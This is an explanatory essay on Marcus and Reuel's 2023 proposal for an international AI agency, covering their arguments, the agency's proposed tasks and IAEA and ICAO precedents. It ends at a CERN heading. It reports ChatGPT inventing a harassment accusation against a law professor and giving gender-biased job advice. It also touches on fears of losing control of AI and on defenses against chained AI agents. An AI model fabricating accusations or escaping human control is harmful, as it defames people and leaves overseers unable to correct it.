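# Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel's 2023 proposal for an International Agency for AI

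## Who were Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, and what prompted their proposal?

In April 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the doctoral student Anka Reuel published the essay *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist. They called for "a global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" (IAAI), in which governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, academics and the wider public would work out how to keep AI safe. The agency was never created, though AI companies and the United Nations soon joined the debate over what form an international AI body should take.

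The essay appeared a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, which Marcus and Reuel described as the fastest-growing consumer internet application of all time. They called the new tools astonishingly fun to play with, then listed their dangers. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had warned of more cybercrime. Many AI experts expected a flood of misinformation before the 2024 American presidential election, and scientists had warned that the tools could help someone design new toxins. Last, Marcus and Reuel mentioned that "others speculate" about a long-term danger to humanity.

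### The authors

Marcus, the better known of the two, is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He came to AI from the study of how children learn language. In the early 1990s he worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker at MIT on the English past tense, comparing the mistakes children make ("breaked" for "broke") with those of early neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said he learned from that work that the networks did well when a new case was close to the examples they had learned from, and badly when it was far away. In an experiment he published in 1999, babies who had listened to two minutes of nonsense sentences built on a fixed pattern could tell when the pattern changed, which the neural networks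 of the day could not do.

He has made much the same complaint ever since about deep learning, the technique of training large, many-layered neural networks on huge amounts of data. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus set out ten problems with the technique and suggested that it "may well be approaching a wall". His complaint about reliability held up better than that forecast, since deep learning kept improving and produced the chatbots that alarmed him in 2023.

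Marcus has also worked in the industry he criticizes. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning startup that Uber bought in 2016, and then launched Uber's AI research lab (Joyner, 2017, *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*). In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the prevailing methods were not leading to AI that people can trust.

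Reuel was at a much earlier stage of her career. She was studying for a PhD in computer science at Stanford and was a founding member of KIRA, a think tank that promotes responsible AI. The essay carries both names and does not specify who contributed which arguments. Marcus alone wrote the earlier and later pieces that explain the reasoning in more depth, so Reuel may not have shared every view in them.

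### What the chatbots got wrong

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to go together and writes by predicting what is likely to come next. This is a different task from checking facts, and The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) explained that the models had no reliable way to verify their own output. The fluent, plausible but false statements that result are usually called hallucinations.

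Marcus and Reuel's example was a law professor whom ChatGPT had linked to a sexual harassment case that never happened. They did not name him, but the details match those of Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, had asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools, and for at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. Three of the five examples it gave appeared to be false. In one, ChatGPT placed Turley at Georgetown University, described a class trip to Alaska, and quoted a Washington Post article dated March 21, 2018. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) replied that he had never taught at Georgetown, gone to Alaska with students, or been accused of sexual harassment. The Post could not find the article.

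The Washington Post then put Volokh's question to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's newer model GPT-4, and Bing repeated the claim about Turley. Its listed sources included a USA Today column in which Turley had explained that the story was false.

Turley suspected bias in the people who program such systems or in the data that goes into them. Marcus and Reuel gave a more mundane explanation, that the system had connected bits of text that were statistically related but did not belong together. Their explanation seems to fit better, because Volokh had asked for five examples with quotations, and a program that generates plausible text will produce five even if there aren't five real ones.

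The case is strong evidence that chatbots were unreliable, but weaker evidence for an international agency, because the open question was one of American law. Congress had long ago shielded online services from liability for what other people post on them, and the lawyers The Post consulted did not know whether that shield covered text written by a company's own chatbot. An American court could settle that without help from abroad. A second case in the same report supports the argument better, though Marcus and Reuel did not use it. Brian Hood, a mayor in Australia, was threatening to sue OpenAI over false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. An American product had caused a legal problem in another country, and it could do so wherever people used it.

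Marcus and Reuel added that OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4 had acknowledged 12 serious concerns without offering firm solutions to any. At least one of these, hallucination, remains a problem. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, gives results from two tests. In one, which measures how often models introduce false information when they summarize documents, the top 15 models had rates between 1.8% and 5.4%. In the other, a set of 6,000 factual questions that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals, hallucination rates ran from 22% to 94% across 26 models. The two scales are not comparable, but the spread suggests how much hallucination depends on the model and the task.

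### Thirty-seven laws and little coordination

By the spring of 2023, governments had started to respond in different ways. Marcus and Reuel wrote that 37 regulations mentioning AI had passed around the world in the past year. Italy had banned ChatGPT, Britain proposed splitting oversight among several agencies instead of having a central regulator, and American states were writing differing laws. Marcus and Reuel called this an "uneven, loophole-ridden patchwork". They thought it was bad for companies too, since no developer would want to build a separate model for every jurisdiction and work out each one's rules from scratch.

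The figure of 37 almost certainly comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, which came out the same month. Its researchers searched the legislative records of 127 countries for laws containing the words "artificial intelligence", and found one from 2016 and 37 from 2022. Marcus and Reuel correctly described the number as a count of measures *mentioning* AI, but a reader could easily mistake it for a count of laws regulating AI. One of the 37 set the rules for a creative industries park in the Kyrgyz Republic. Another created a commission to review education in the Philippines, and named AI among the forces changing what schools need to teach. An American law provided for AI training for federal procurement staff. A Spanish provision came closer to what most people would call AI regulation. It covered bias and transparency in the algorithms that public bodies use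 to make decisions, but applied only "whenever technically feasible".

Sixteen countries passed the 37 laws, and the United States, Spain and the Philippines accounted for 18 of them. Only 31 of the 127 countries had passed any law mentioning AI since 2016. The count does not really show that national rules were conflicting, since most countries had no AI laws. The contrast between Italy and Britain is better evidence for Marcus and Reuel's point. The lack of laws elsewhere arguably supports a different point, that many countries had not begun regulating AI.

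Later counts have not risen steadily either. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put the number at 30 for 2023 and 40 for 2024, and still listed 2022 as the record year, which implies a revised 2022 figure above 40. The 2026 edition changed the method and covered only G20 countries, so its numbers do not extend the series. Its warning that a single major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones also applies to the original 37.

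By contrast, Marcus and Reuel saw plenty of agreement on the principles of safety, transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness. They also cited a new poll by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, in which 91% of about 13,000 people in 11 countries agreed that AI needs to be carefully managed. That statement is easy to agree with, and people who do may still want their own government to manage AI rather than an international agency.

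### The forerunner of 2017

Marcus had wanted an international AI project for almost six years by then. In a July 2017 New York Times op-ed, "Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward", he complained that AI did not work well enough. He wrote that no machine could read as reliably as a sixth grader, and he doubted that either of the two existing ways of funding research would change that.

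Marcus thought university labs were too small to build a machine that truly reads. Such a machine has to parse sentences, connect them with other knowledge, and work out what the writer implied, and he reckoned that each of these was a lifetime of work for a single lab. Corporate labs had the money but spent it on narrow problems with a quick return, such as placing advertisements. He envied CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where thousands of scientists pursue a few well-defined goals and share their results with the world. He wanted a similar international mission for AI, with the results as a public good, and later called the idea a "CERN for AI".

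In the autumn of 2023, Marcus recalled that he had been focusing on AI for medicine, but the op-ed only partly supports this. The mission he proposed in it was teaching machines to read, and he mentioned medicine only once, as one of the grander projects that better AI might make possible.

In that later piece, Marcus applied his earlier argument about money to AI safety. He wrote that some problems may be too complex for individual labs and of too little financial interest to companies like Google and Meta. He granted that every large technology company was making some effort on safety, but said these efforts had not added up to much. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, or that users could not trick it into saying unethical things.

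In 2017, Marcus thought corporate research was unlikely to produce major breakthroughs, and he dismissed OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, as tiny next to CERN. OpenAI went on to build ChatGPT, which weakened that part of his 2017 case. The remaining claim is narrower and probably sounder. Companies will pay for abilities they can sell, and may neglect work that benefits everyone but has no obvious buyer. The Economist essay applies this to tools for measuring and detecting misinformation, which Marcus and Reuel thought might need independent funding.

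### Why someone who doubted AGI wanted a global body

Marcus did not believe that human-level AI was close. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) reported him saying so at the AI for Good summit in June 2017, and he said it again in March 2023, weeks before the Economist essay. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that large language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities, and called them an "off-ramp" on the road to it. Some readers thought he had changed his mind when, that same week, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems and publicly shared the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

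Marcus argued that people had tied danger too closely to intelligence. He thought power mattered more, and that power often comes down to access, since "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". He therefore distinguished AGI risk, the danger of superintelligent machines beyond human control, from "MAI risk", the danger of mediocre AI. Mediocre AI is unreliable, but huge numbers of people use it and companies connect it to the outside world. Language models had been fairly harmless when they were laboratory curiosities, but by 2023 criminals knew about them, and one startup had just raised $350 million to let them operate more or less any software.

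Marcus thought AI could do great harm even if machines never became intelligent. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (June 2023), he described a scenario in which people use AI to manipulate markets, the victims wrongly blame Russia, and the conflict escalates, possibly to nuclear war. He said only that he did not know whether AI threatened human extinction.

Marcus saw control as a problem common to both kinds of risk. Hinton feared losing control of machines that improve themselves. Marcus did not know when such machines would arrive, but he saw that people had little control over existing systems. He suggested treating today's models as a dress rehearsal for later ones that might be harder to manage. On this view, work on present harms also prepares for distant ones, and one institution can reasonably take on both.

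Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, pushed back by asking where AI belonged in a ranking of the world's dangers. Marcus called the ranking a red herring, saying that doctors still treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore the smaller risk, but it is less help to an agency with a limited budget, which has to decide how much to spend on election fakes and how much on machines that do not exist yet. Marcus ran into that problem himself within months, when he complained ahead of Britain's November 2023 AI summit that the organizers seemed to be concentrating on long-term risk and asked for a more balanced portfolio.

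In May 2023, Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Hinton disagreed about whether neural networks understand anything, and probably about how near AGI was. But Hinton had just told The New York Times that the best hope was for leading scientists to collaborate on ways of controlling the technology, and Marcus took this as support for something very like the IAAI. That is a generous reading, since scientists can collaborate without a new agency or government backing. Still, both men wanted international work on controlling AI, despite their opposite views of it.

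In a later Fortune article, which Futurism reported on, Marcus still treated AGI as science fiction. His case for a global body does not depend on his being right. If AGI is closer than he thinks, the danger of losing control becomes more urgent, and criminals can still misuse mediocre systems in the meantime.

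## What was the agency supposed to do?

Marcus and Reuel describe the agency's design in one sentence of *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, and most of the terms in that sentence could describe more than one kind of agency. The agency was to be global, neutral and non-profit, with "guidance and buy-in" from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, academics and the public. Its aim would be "collaboratively finding governance and technical solutions" to promote safe, secure and peaceful AI.

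Marcus and Reuel described the agency as global, neutral and non-profit. "Global" is the clearest of these terms, though they did not say whether every country had to join before the agency could start work. "Neutral" is less clear because they did not say between whom. An agency could be neutral between the United States and China and still favor large companies over small ones. "Non-profit" rules out a business, but it could describe either a small charity or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material under agreements between states.

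Companies that guide the agency, rather than just buying in and accepting its work, may steer it away from themselves. Marcus saw this danger, writing in Communications of the ACM that he feared regulatory capture, in which governments make rules that entrench established companies and do too little for everyone else. He and Reuel may have listed academics, non-profits and the public as a counterweight, but they did not say how much influence each group would have.

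Marcus and Reuel appear to describe a fairly gentle agency. It would convene experts, develop tools, address policy questions and give guidance. They never said in the essay that it would license a model, fine a company or forbid anything. Marcus (2023) made the same case that month in a TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*. The organizers described him as calling for a global nonprofit "to regulate the tech", which is stronger than anything in the essay.

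Marcus and Reuel also used the words "safe, secure and peaceful" in their account of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they noted has inspection rights. They offered it as one precedent and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose member states take its advice but make their own laws, as a softer one. They did not choose between the two.

### Three jobs for the agency

Marcus and Reuel expected each industry to need its own guidelines. They gave three examples of what the agency might work on, each with a policy task and a technical task.

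In the first, an employer gives ChatGPT a job candidate's entire file and asks for a judgment. People have long agreed that gender should not decide who gets a job, and Marcus and Reuel noted that some safeguards already existed for older, more interpretable AI. But nobody can trace how ChatGPT reaches its judgment, and they saw no way to ensure that the judgment would be unbiased. They called this an "off-label" use, after the medical term for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. The agency's policy task was to work out what to do about such uses, and its technical task was to build tools for auditing chatbots.

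Marcus gave an example of this sort of bias in his TED talk. A user listed her interests and asked a chatbot to suggest jobs. When she added that she was a woman, it suggested fashion, and when she changed "woman" to "man", it replaced fashion with engineering. An auditor could run the same kind of test on thousands of job applications, changing only the applicant's gender and counting how often the decision changes.

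Such a tool would be as useful in Brazil as in France, so it makes sense for countries to build it together. The policy task is harder to share because employment law differs from country to country. An international agency could advise on whether the employer or the maker of the chatbot is responsible for a biased verdict, but national courts and legislatures would probably have to decide.

The second example is misinformation. On the policy side, Marcus and Reuel thought the agency could consider how to penalize people who spread it widely. On the technical side, they wanted the agency to begin by measuring how much misinformation there is, how quickly it is growing, and how much AI contributes to it. They wrote that existing technology was better at generating misinformation than at detecting it.

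Measuring misinformation requires defining it first, and governments disagree about what is false. Some use the word for any reporting they dislike. An agency that was neutral between governments would struggle to agree on a definition, especially if penalties depended on it. Measuring AI's share is harder still, because it also requires a way to tell what AI wrote from what people wrote.

Even so, measurement seems a better starting point for an international body than punishment. At a Senate hearing in May 2023 (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024), Senator Chris Coons pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN scientific body. He said it had helped countries agree on what was happening to the climate even where they disagreed about strategy. An AI agency could similarly publish estimates under several definitions of misinformation and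 leave the penalties to governments.

The third example, programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, was new at the time. These programs chained AI systems together to pursue a goal, with one system setting tasks for another. Marcus and Reuel worried that amateurs could now build assemblies of unreliable systems controlling other unreliable systems, which nobody could easily debug or even understand. They quoted Marek Rosa, the head of an AI company, who imagined billions of AI agents running in apps and servers and wanted new ideas for defending against them. The agency's technical task was to develop such defenses, perhaps a kind of antivirus software for AI agents. Its policy task was to give swift advice on new developments like these, with experts on call.

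Advice of this kind has to come quickly, but Marcus and Reuel also wanted governments, companies and the public worldwide to have a say, and they called designing such a collaboration an enormous job. A standing panel of experts could publish advice without waiting for everyone else to agree. It is less clear who would have to follow that advice. AutoGPT, for example, was open-source software written by someone outside OpenAI, so no large company controlled its release.

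Marcus went further at the Senate hearing, saying that AutoGPT frightened him and that an external agency should be able to demand reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. That comes close to a power to block releases. For this power to be effective against software like AutoGPT, it would have to apply to individual programmers in every country.

### Why did it have to be global?

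Marcus and Reuel gave several reasons for working internationally, and these do not all support the same kind of body.

Marcus and Reuel wanted an international agency partly because a patchwork of national laws has loopholes. They did not explain how anyone would exploit these, but the problem is familiar from taxation. A company can settle where the rules are weakest and still reach customers everywhere through the internet. Common rules would fix this if every country had to follow them, but an agency's advice would not, because the countries with the weakest rules might gain the most from ignoring it. Closing the loopholes would therefore require a stricter system than the aviation model as they described it.

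Marcus and Reuel also thought companies would not want to build a different model for each jurisdiction. Marcus later told senators that this could mean training 190 models, one for every country, with a large climate impact. How serious the problem is depends on what the rules cover. If countries disagree about what a chatbot may say, a company can often train one model and add different filters for each country, but filters won't help with disagreements about training data, because the data has already shaped the model.

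Marcus (2023) himself proposed a rule of the second kind in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to senators dated June 13, 2023. He recommended that companies use copyrighted work only when its owners opt in. If the United States alone adopted that rule, a company would have to train a separate model for Americans or follow the American rule everywhere. Many companies would probably follow it everywhere because the American market is so large. That would produce a common standard without any agency, but the countries with the biggest markets would in effect set the rules for everyone else.

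Marcus and Reuel also worried about early choices that become hard to undo. They suggested that better decisions about privacy and anonymity in the internet's early days might have led to less trolling. That example is debatable, since plenty of people are abusive under their own names. The general point is more convincing, but it is mainly a reason to act early, which a single government can do.

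The agency itself also calls for care, because founders in a hurry could lock in a bad voting system or the wrong members. Marcus and Reuel seem to have felt the tension between care and speed. They wrote that decisions must be made thoughtfully, and then that there was not a lot of time to waste.

Their argument about research is probably the best one for an international body. If companies have too little commercial reason to build tools that detect misinformation, any government could pay for them, but each has a reason to wait for another to go first because every country would benefit. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and a common solution is to share the cost. This is a good case for a shared research fund or laboratory but a much weaker one for a regulator, since a laboratory would need access to companies' systems and no power to punish anyone.

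### How much support was there?

Marcus and Reuel wrote that the time for such an agency had come, "as Google CEO Sundar Pichai himself said" two days before the essay appeared. This seems to overstate Pichai's position. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, he had said that there should eventually be global guidelines for AI. Countries can agree on guidelines without creating an agency, and Marcus and Reuel wanted "immediate development" rather than eventual action.

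Marcus and Reuel also read a lot into the poll in which 91% of people agreed that AI needs careful management. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) report the poll in *Preliminary Survey Results*. They surveyed 13,350 adults in January and February 2023, 4,000 in the United States and 9,350 in ten European countries. They excluded people who failed both attention checks and weighted the answers to match each population. Participants read the statement that AI "is a technology that requires careful management", and could totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, totally disagree or say they didn't know. In the United States, 91% of all participants agreed, including 71% who totally agreed. In Europe, 92% agreed.

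The survey was large and fairly careful, but Dreksler and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the question encourages people to agree, and suggested that changes over time were more informative. In 2018, 83% of Americans had agreed, so support for careful management seems to have grown.

The question also did not specify who should do the managing, so agreeing with it does not imply support for an international agency. Dreksler and colleagues concluded that developers, policymakers and others still needed to figure out what kind of management or regulation would satisfy the public.

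The sample didn't include anyone in Asia, Africa or Latin America either, although a global agency would affect people there too. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI*, a later review of the research, also focused on North America and Europe and cautioned that public attitudes can vary.

Stanford HAI reported in its 2026 index that an average of 54% of people across the countries surveyed trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

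The result for the European Union suggests that many people can trust a body above the national level. But the EU passes binding laws, and Marcus and Reuel had not decided whether their agency would have any similar power. The low figures for the United States and China may be a reason to want a neutral agency, though it would still need both countries to cooperate.

### National powers and international ones

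Marcus described more specific powers when he spoke on his own in the TED talk, where he divided the agency's work into governance and research. On governance, he contrasted medicines, which companies test in phases before selling them widely, with chatbots, which AI companies could release to 100 million people at once. He suggested that before releasing a system, developers should have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to release, which outsiders can examine.

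At the Senate hearing a month later, Marcus proposed much the same ideas for American regulation. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules in plain English, Marcus first called for a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews for medicines. He also wanted a nimble agency to monitor products after release, with the authority to recall them, and research funding for AI that can reason about what it is doing.

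Marcus's written answers in June gave more detail. Before a large-scale release, a company would have to submit a safety case to outside experts, who could demand more data or further safeguards. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. After a release, auditors with government support would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. Marcus also wanted licensing and watermarking, so that people could trace harm to the system responsible, and a national agency to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps in the law.

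The global agency got one line in this list, as something to work towards "to coordinate international policy". Marcus did not say whether each of the other powers was national or international. But he was answering American senators and suggested the FDA's organization chart as a starting point, so it is reasonable to read the reviews, audits, licenses and recalls as jobs for national governments.

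Marcus described a similar division of labor in GZERO Media's *Regulating AI*. He argued that every nation should have its own AI agency or cabinet-level position, and that global governance should keep safety standards the same from country to country.

This arrangement is more practical than giving all the work to a new international body, since governments already have courts and inspectors. It also makes the agency's coordinating role more important than that single line suggests, because if each national regulator decides for itself what counts as a good safety case, companies will face the same patchwork that Marcus and Reuel complained about.

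In his opening statement to the Senate, Marcus gave an international body a larger role in research, saying that the world may ultimately need something like CERN, but focused on AI safety instead of physics. This resembles the research side of the agency he proposed in his TED talk, though he did not say whether he meant one institution or two.

The comparison with drug trials is imperfect. Stanford Medicine (2025) pointed out that regulators can evaluate a pill before it goes on sale because it stays the same, while medical AI tools can change as they learn from new data. Their performance also depends on where they are used, so a sepsis alert might work perfectly in one hospital and fail in another with different staffing. Marcus's audits and recalls would catch some of these failures, but only after the system was in use.

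A chatbot is even harder to test than a drug because it has no single purpose. A drug company runs a trial for a particular disease, but people might ask a chatbot about job candidates, medicines or anything else. Marcus also didn't say where the full review should begin, between a small research release and one that reaches 100 million people.

### What Marcus and Reuel left open

Marcus and Reuel's proposal left out details that would largely determine what the agency could do. A short magazine essay can't be expected to include a full charter, and they said that finding the right model would take time.

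The agency's legal basis is the biggest gap in the proposal. A non-profit is usually a private organization that its founders register under one country's law. They can set it up quickly and fund it with donations, but it has no authority over companies or governments that do not want to cooperate. A treaty organization also does not make a profit, but states create it by negotiating and ratifying an agreement, which can take years. Through that agreement, they can bind themselves to its rules and agree to let its inspectors in.

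Marcus did not rule out either route. In the Q&A after his TED talk, he said it was unclear whether the United Nations or individual nations could cooperate on this, or whether philanthropists would have to pay. About two weeks later, he appealed to philanthropists for help. When Senator Coons asked him which international body should lead the discussion, he said that the UN and its cultural agency, UNESCO, should have a strong voice, and that things might or might not work under them. He did not feel qualified to name the right model, and when Senator Dick Durbin asked how an international body would get its authority, he said this was probably over his pay grade.

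Membership and voting would depend on whether the agency was created by treaty. The members of a treaty organization are normally states, but Marcus and Reuel also wanted companies, academics and the public to be involved. They did not say whether these groups would vote, advise or only attend. They also did not say whether every country would have an equal vote, or whether the agency could begin without China.

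Marcus and Reuel gave no budget for the agency. In his written answers, Marcus said that AI companies should pay for inspections of their training data, but he was discussing copyright and government inspectors, not an international agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that AI companies would "run circles around" any new regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise. An international agency would have the same problem, because it would compete with those companies for staff.

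Marcus came closest to describing the agency's power over companies in *A very very brief history of AI so far*, his slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund in May 2023. He wrote that a voluntary agency would be "a good start" but "maybe not enough in long run". He seems to have wanted to begin with cooperation and perhaps add compulsion later, but the slides do not cover when that should happen or who would decide.

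Marcus and Reuel mentioned penalties only for people who spread misinformation on a wide scale, and only as a question for the agency to study. They did not propose any penalty for a company that refused an audit or a government that ignored the agency's advice.

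## What do the nuclear, aviation and physics precedents show?

In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, Marcus and Reuel gave the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) about a sentence each and did not mention CERN, which Marcus on his own had been proposing as a model since 2017. The three organizations do very different work, but states created all of them by treaty, so those states had to settle the questions about membership, votes and money that Marcus and Reuel left open.

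### An inspection agency that began without general inspections

The IAEA goes back to President Dwight Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), which he gave at the United Nations on December 8. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this stock and share it out for use in farming, medicine and power generation. Eisenhower thought a great virtue of the plan was that countries could start it "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to set up worldwide inspection.

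The United States had already proposed a stricter plan in 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch called for an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it. Eisenhower's proposal for a bank of nuclear material got further, and would have required much less of countries.

Diplomats took almost three years to turn the speech into a treaty. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016), 81 nations unanimously approved the agency's statute on October 23, 1956, and it came into force on July 29, 1957. Eighteen states had to ratify it first, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

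Every member of the International Atomic Energy Agency has one vote in its General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. Members split the agency's running costs roughly as they split the UN's. A smaller Board of Governors makes most decisions. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), who compared five international security agreements, found that 13 of the board's 35 seats go to countries on the basis of their nuclear capability, while the General Conference elects the other 22. The same formula for AI would give the United States and China seats for as long as they lead the field, but would give companies, academics and the public no votes.

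Marcus and Reuel wrote that the 81 countries approved the IAEA's statute to "promote safe, secure and peaceful nuclear technologies". The phrase, which they put in quotation marks, comes from the *History* page on the agency's website, a modern summary, and does not appear in the statute. That page was probably their source for the whole passage, since it also mentions "deep fears" and the unanimous vote of 81 nations.

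The slip is small, but it makes the agency of 1956 look more like a safety regulator than it was. Under Article II of its statute, the IAEA's first aim is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Its second is to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. An AI agency with the same aims would spend much of its time promoting the use of AI.

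Marcus and Reuel also wrote, correctly, that the agency came "with inspection rights", but these covered only projects that the agency itself supported, or cases where the countries concerned asked for safeguards. In those cases, Article XII gives inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to see. A country that neither took the agency's help nor asked for safeguards could join, vote and run its own reactors for years without being inspected.

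### From declaration to Security Council

The inspections that people now associate with the IAEA came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. A tutorial from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, explains that comprehensive safeguards became mandatory for those countries after the treaty came into force in 1970. The process runs roughly like this:

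1. The government declares how much nuclear material it has and of what type. The IAEA then has to verify that the declaration is both correct and complete, according to the Arms Control Association.
2. Each facility counts and measures its material and sends in an itemized list. As Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes, the list gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, and any changes since the last report. The IAEA uses these lists to calculate whether anything has gone missing.
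3. Inspectors visit and check the records against the material itself. Government officials may accompany them but may not delay them.
4. Inspectors who find a violation tell the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
5. The Board calls on the country to fix the problem, and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The IAEA has little power of its own after that. It can stop its assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend a country's membership rights. These penalties hurt only a country that wants something from the agency. Marcus and Reuel's agency would have had less to withhold, because a published tool for detecting misinformation is available to everyone, including governments that ignore the agency's advice.

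Only the Security Council can impose binding international sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. If an AI agency referred its most serious cases to the council, the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, could each block a response.

Those five permanent members are also the NPT's recognized nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards. They have made voluntary agreements instead. So the strictest inspections fall on countries that have promised not to build the bomb. This arrangement would not suit AI, because an agency would most need to inspect the countries with the most advanced systems.

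### What Iraq and North Korea exposed

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq also had a secret weapons program, much of it at undeclared sites. The checks had worked as designed, but they could not account for material that Iraq had not declared.

According to NTI, the cases that persuaded the IAEA it needed more tools included Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa had revealed that it secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol. Its main aim, according to an IAEA document hosted by Iran Watch, is to give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. Countries that sign it must give information about their whole nuclear fuel cycle, and an IAEA overview lists the places inspectors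 may then visit, from uranium mines to waste sites.

States can choose whether to sign safeguards agreements. According to the IAEA's *Legally bound*, 181 states had comprehensive agreements in force in September 2022, but only 141 had an additional protocol. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, had agreements covering only specified materials and facilities. Still, the IAEA applied safeguards of some kind in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

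North Korea is the harder case for anyone who wants to copy the IAEA, because the inspectors caught the problem there. In 1992 they found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their analysis. North Korea then refused to let them into two sites that might have explained the difference, and the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. After a decade of negotiations and broken agreements, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

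Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noticed a similar limit in June 2025, during the attacks on Iran. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he supports such an agency and thinks it would need technical expertise and a reputation for sticking to the facts. He wrote that the IAEA arguably has both and that nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but that "bombs are still falling". A related article in War on the Rocks argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Inspectors can help the United States and China trust each other if both want to limit some kind of AI, but if either doesn't, inspectors will mostly just record the race between them.

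The IAEA's history gives some support to Marcus's idea of starting with a voluntary agency, since a weak agency later acquired stronger powers. Carnegie Endowment (2017) noted that outside events and dramatic nuclear incidents had expanded some of the IAEA's activities well beyond those foreseen in its statute. But it took the discovery of a secret bomb program to bring about the Additional Protocol, which came more than 43 years after Eisenhower's speech.

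### ICAO's standards are stronger than advice

Marcus and Reuel were right that ICAO's members make their own laws, but those members owe it rather more than a polite hearing.

In September 1944, the United States invited allied and neutral governments to a conference in Chicago. On December 7, 52 states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which set up ICAO. They could build on an earlier air navigation commission that many countries had belonged to between the wars. The Soviet Union stayed away and joined only in 1970, so a global agency can begin its work without one of the great powers. It is more doubtful that an AI agency could do much without China, because China builds some of the systems that would concern the agency.

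Under Article 37 of the convention, members promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards on matters such as pilot licenses, airworthiness and air traffic control. Each government writes the standards into its own law, and its own inspectors, rather than ICAO, enforce them on airlines.

A government can depart from a standard, but under Article 38 it must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO then tells the other members. The convention also requires countries to recognize each other's pilot licenses and airworthiness certificates, but only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A country that falls short therefore risks having other countries turn its aircraft away.

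For its first half-century, ICAO mostly accepted governments' assurances that they met its standards. In 1999 it began mandatory audits, which check whether a country has adequate aviation laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether it fixes known safety problems. The audits cover governments, not individual airlines, and ICAO cannot fine anyone or ground a plane. Its members can suspend the vote of a state that defies a ruling in a dispute, but most of the pressure comes from other countries, which can refuse entry to a state's aircraft. Reuel later co-wrote *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an AI version of this arrangement.

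ICAO and the IAEA both began by relying largely on what governments chose to tell them, and got stronger checks decades later. A new agency would probably also start with weak checks whichever one it copied, so the choice between a "strict" nuclear model and a "softer" aviation one looks less stark than it does in the essay.

### CERN has money and machines but no authority

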